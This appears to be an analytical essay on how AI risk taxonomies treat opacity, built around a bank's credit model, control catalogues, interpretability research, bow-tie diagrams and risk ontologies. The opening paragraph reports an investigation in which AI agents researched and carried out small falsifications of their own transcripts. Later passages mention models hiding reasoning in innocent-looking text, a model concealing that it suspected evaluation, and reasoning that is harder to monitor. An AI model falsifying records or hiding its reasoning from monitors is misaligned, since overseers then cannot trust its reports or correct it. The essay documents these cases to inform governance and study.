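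The later investigation ran into other kinds of opacity. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that their evidence was a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Running the monitor would have addressed the unread reasoning, but not the falsified transcripts or the unavailable model.

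### Closing the row with a document

In the bank's register, the control for "lack of transparency in the credit model" might be "obtain documentation from the supplier". The software company sends 40 pages on the model's purpose, training data and accuracy, and the manager files them and marks the row closed. The document may be excellent and necessary, but the analysts still can't tell how the model combined the facts about an applicant, the loan officer can't understand the document, and nobody has written to the woman who wanted a van.

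The row describes something missing from the model, and the manager has in good faith supplied a document that fits the description. If the row had been "loan officers cannot give the main reasons for a refusal", the manager could not have closed it with that document. The manager would have had to ask a few loan officers for their reasons, change the facts they cited in the model's inputs and see whether the score moved.

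Gipiškis and colleagues list a similar check for tools that explain models. An engineer randomises the model's parameters or its data and runs the tool again. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't depend on the model and is useless for understanding it. Some tools for image models fail this check because they highlight the edges of objects regardless of the model.

Eticas' online entry *Transparency & Explainability* has the same gap between the problem and the paperwork meant to address it. The auditing company defines the risk as people being unable to understand how a system works, what it does or why it produces specific outputs. It then matches the risk to outside requirements, including ISO/IEC 42001's controls on documentation and information for interested parties, and the disclosure mechanisms and "transparency policy" in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A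 company could meet all of these requirements and still employ loan officers who don't understand the model. Eticas also lists Article 13 of the AI Act, which is harder to satisfy with documents alone because it requires that deployers can interpret a system's output.

### What the catalogues of controls offer

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the MIT repository, collects 831 mitigation measures from 13 frameworks and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. One category, "Transparency & Accountability", contains 171 measures. The same research programme therefore classifies a lack of transparency as a risk and transparency as a control.

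Nearly four-fifths of the 171 measures involve releasing information, such as documentation, risk disclosures, incident reports and descriptions of how a company governs itself. Another 19 give outsiders access to a system, and 19 more concern users' rights, including requests for explanations. No subcategory is devoted to interpretability, although Saeri and colleagues mention it in their introduction as one of the approaches specific to AI. A programme to train staff in AI literacy is among the 16 measures they could not classify. Someone who looks for remedies for "lack of transparency" in the category with the matching name will therefore find many for secrecy, but few for complexity or a lack of expertise.

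These counts reflect what the 13 frameworks cover, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they don't measure importance or use. They considered grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses, but other arrangements accommodated more of the measures. Seven frameworks explicitly link their measures to risks, two do so implicitly and four don't. Saeri and colleagues call linking measures to risks a "critical next step". They also note that the frameworks focus on developers of the most capable general-purpose models and cover purchasers, users and regulators less, which makes them less useful to a bank that rents a credit model.

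Gipiškis and colleagues list risk sources and measures in the same catalogue. Their section on interpretability and explainability has six of each, and some correspond directly. For example, a model may hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and paraphrasing the text can remove some of the hidden message. Another measure makes a result understandable without simplifying the model. A language model proposes routes for a robot, a conventional program simulates them, and the robot takes the best one. People can check the chosen route even though they cannot follow how the language model produced it.

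Four of the six risk sources in that section concern the explanation tools themselves. People may read too much into a tool's results, attackers may manipulate the explanation without changing the model's answer, and the tool may fail to reveal a model's bias. Someone who learns which parts of a model handle safety could also use that knowledge to weaken them. An interpretability tool is thus a control on one risk and a source of others, and a manager who recorded it only as a control would miss the risks it creates.

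IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is a set of open-source tools built around its atlas of AI risks. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, it includes knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked entries, and AI assistance with compliance. Linked entries suit opacity because the atlas already separates unexplainable output from missing documentation, so each can be linked to its own control. However, Galdon Clavell and colleagues think IBM's emphasis on automated detection gives too little weight to governance and human judgement. They work for a firm that sells human judgement, but opacity is a good example of their point, because software that scans a model's output can find an insult or a leaked address but can't determine whether a loan officer understood the score.

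### How far interpretability tools have got

Tools for understanding complex models are improving, though not in the way many researchers had hoped. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding its models' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, reports that the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

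*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text using two copies of the model. The first copy receives the model's activations, which are the numbers inside it at a particular point in its processing, and writes a description of them. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

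Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents using this method did better than those using others. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even easy to interpret. A description could read well and still be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

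Lindsey writes that better tools for inspecting activations are becoming more urgent because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

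Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, are predictable and that a short description can capture what each one does. Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, discusses an older image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis. If it holds, some complexity comes from design choices that engineers can change. But knowing what each neuron does is not yet enough to explain why a model refused a particular loan.

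These tools are mainly useful to people who already have access to a model's internals. A regulator could use them only if the developer gave it access or ran them on its behalf. Progress in understanding complex models would therefore make secrecy more harmful, because companies would be withholding models that outsiders could otherwise understand.

### An auditor's attempt to separate risks from mechanisms

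Galdon Clavell and colleagues want a classification that auditors can act on, and they complain that most taxonomies confuse risks with the mechanisms by which they surface and with their causes. An auditor needs to identify the risk to know what to measure, the mechanisms to know where to look, and the causes to know what to recommend. Their example of a confused list puts "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity in the development team. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors distinguish diseases from symptoms and treatments.

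The approach works well for leaks of personal data. A model can reveal details somebody gave it earlier in a conversation, or it can repeat details from its training data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how to grade the first kind of leak using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. They convert each rate into a severity score and base the grade on the worst score, which gives the model an E on a scale from A to E.

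Transparency is harder to fit into this scheme. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe risks as abstract harms, such as worse outcomes for a protected group. But they define the transparency risk as AI systems operating "without adequate explanation of their functioning, decision rationale, or performance", which limits understanding and accountability. An inadequate explanation looks more like a reason why nobody notices worse outcomes than a harm in itself. "Transparency and Explainability" is still one of their ten categories of risk, with separate groups of entries for explainability and for communication and disclosure.

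They have practical reasons to keep it. Their clients must comply with rules such as Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act and need somewhere to record the results. They also create a separate entry for each risk that needs its own test, and checking whether a bank tells applicants about its model is a different job from measuring discrimination. An auditor can reasonably organise her work this way, but opacity then gets a category because she can test for it, and that doesn't settle whether it is a harm. Even people who set out to separate risks from mechanisms have trouble doing so when the law turns a mechanism into a duty.

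The category then drops out of the part of their method that turns risks into graded findings, which covers five "core dimensions": bias and fairness, privacy, reliability, security and misuse, and governance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these a prioritised subset and do not explain why transparency isn't among them. One reason may be that transparency is harder to measure, since a computer can count leaked addresses but a person has to read an explanation to find out whether it helps. Governance does include a group of entries called "Documentation and Auditability", so an auditor who kept to the five dimensions could inspect the software company's 40 pages without asking a loan officer what a score meant.

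The method is still young and has been run from start to finish only on parts of privacy and bias. The paper discloses that Eticas keeps most of its mechanisms and severity thresholds private for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the unpublished part handles transparency more cleanly.

### Opacity on a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram separates causes from consequences without requiring a permanent label for each item. Gipiškis and colleagues describe it as a way to assess controls against one unwanted event. The analyst puts the event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its effects on the right. Controls on the left should prevent the event or make it less likely, and those on the right should limit the damage. For the loan, the diagram might contain the following:

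| Causes | Controls before the event | Event | Controls after the event | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread income; a postcode that tracks race | Checks on the data; review of each refusal | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid | Appeal; correction; compensation | No van; lost earnings |

Opacity weakens both the review before the refusal and the appeal after it. It isn't in any of the columns because it is neither the cause of the misreading nor the applicant's loss. Safety engineers call such conditions degradation or escalation factors, and draw them as branches attached to the controls they weaken. The bank can then see that one repair would strengthen both the review and the appeal. It also has no reason to list opacity as a separate loss, so it avoids the double counting in its register.

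This diagram has no place for the applicant whom the bank was right to refuse but who got no explanation. Her case needs a second diagram, with opacity as the event in the middle: "the bank cannot explain a refusal". Its causes would be the supplier's secrecy, the model's complexity and the staff's lack of training, each with its own control, such as an audit clause, a simpler model or a course. The consequences on the right would be the months she spends paying off the wrong debt and perhaps a fine for the bank. This diagram is a better guide to remedies than the row in the register because it shows why the opacity exists. However, if the bank also listed uncorrected mistakes among the consequences and added up the losses from both diagrams, it would again count the same losses twice.

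Bow-ties also represent feedback poorly. If few applicants complain because they don't know why they were refused, the bank has less reason to fix the model, which then refuses more people. Gipiškis and colleagues note that Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis accounts for interactions between parts of a system that a bow-tie leaves out. But it takes longer, because the analyst has to map the whole system and its controls.

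### One item with several roles

A linked vocabulary lets the bank record opacity once and connect it to everything it affects. One example is the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis published in 2022 and based on the draft AI Act and ISO's risk standards. It has separate types for risk sources, risks, consequences, impacts and controls, and defines the relations between them. Pandit and Golpayegani also edit the AI extension of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group maintains. In that vocabulary's list of risks, the same item can be a potential source of risk, a risk, a consequence or an impact, depending on the case.

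In plain words, the bank's entries might look like this:

| Item | Relation | Linked item |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's secrecy | is a source of | Opacity |
| Opacity | is a source of | Wrong refusals that nobody corrects |
| Opacity | has as a consequence | An applicant pays off the wrong debt |
| Right to audit the supplier | reduces | Supplier's secrecy |

Opacity is a consequence in the first row and a source in the second, so nobody has to choose one label for it. A manager could search the database for every loss that results from opacity, or for every control that acts on one of its causes. The audit clause is linked to secrecy, so the manager would not mistake it for a remedy for complexity.

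Someone still has to make the links, and two people may link the same items differently, so some of the disagreement about headings becomes disagreement about links. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their taxonomy to 18 other frameworks by hand and treat the results as tentative. In their example on discrimination, they avoid claiming that a risk is equivalent to a control such as ISO's requirement to assess impacts, because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing". They also note that the W3C vocabulary emphasises legal concepts, such as obligations and purposes, more than technical tests. Neither they nor Saeri's team tested whether links between risks and controls lead people to better remedies. It is reasonable to guess that they would, since a link from a cause to its remedy is at least easier to check than a heading.

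### In defence of the mixed list

The advantage of the mixed list is that people can use it immediately. A bank's risk manager can read MIT's 24 subdomains in a few minutes and ask whether each applies to the bank, while a linked vocabulary might take weeks to fill in. Gipiškis and colleagues defend checklists as one of several tools for finding sources of risk. Safety engineers assume that people make mistakes, and going through a list makes people much less likely to overlook something. Mixing causes and harms hardly matters for this purpose, as long as the list is long enough and the reader doesn't add up the entries.

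A mixed list can also keep its sources' wording. The MIT coders recorded each risk as its author presented it, so someone who has read about "explainability" or a "black box" can find the passage again. If they had sorted everything into sources, events and consequences, they would have had to decide what an author meant when the author hadn't said. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find the repository too large and uneven for planning an audit, but they regard this as a trade-off for being comprehensive. They also think that research, software development, policy and auditing each need their own taxonomy.

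The best argument for the mixed list is that a strict list of harms may omit opacity, as the one from Gipiškis and colleagues does. They cover causes separately, but a busy manager may read only the list of harms, and would then think about opacity only after asking why nobody had noticed the discrimination. If opacity has its own entry, somebody at the bank has to answer for it at every review, though they may not learn much if they only have to produce a document.
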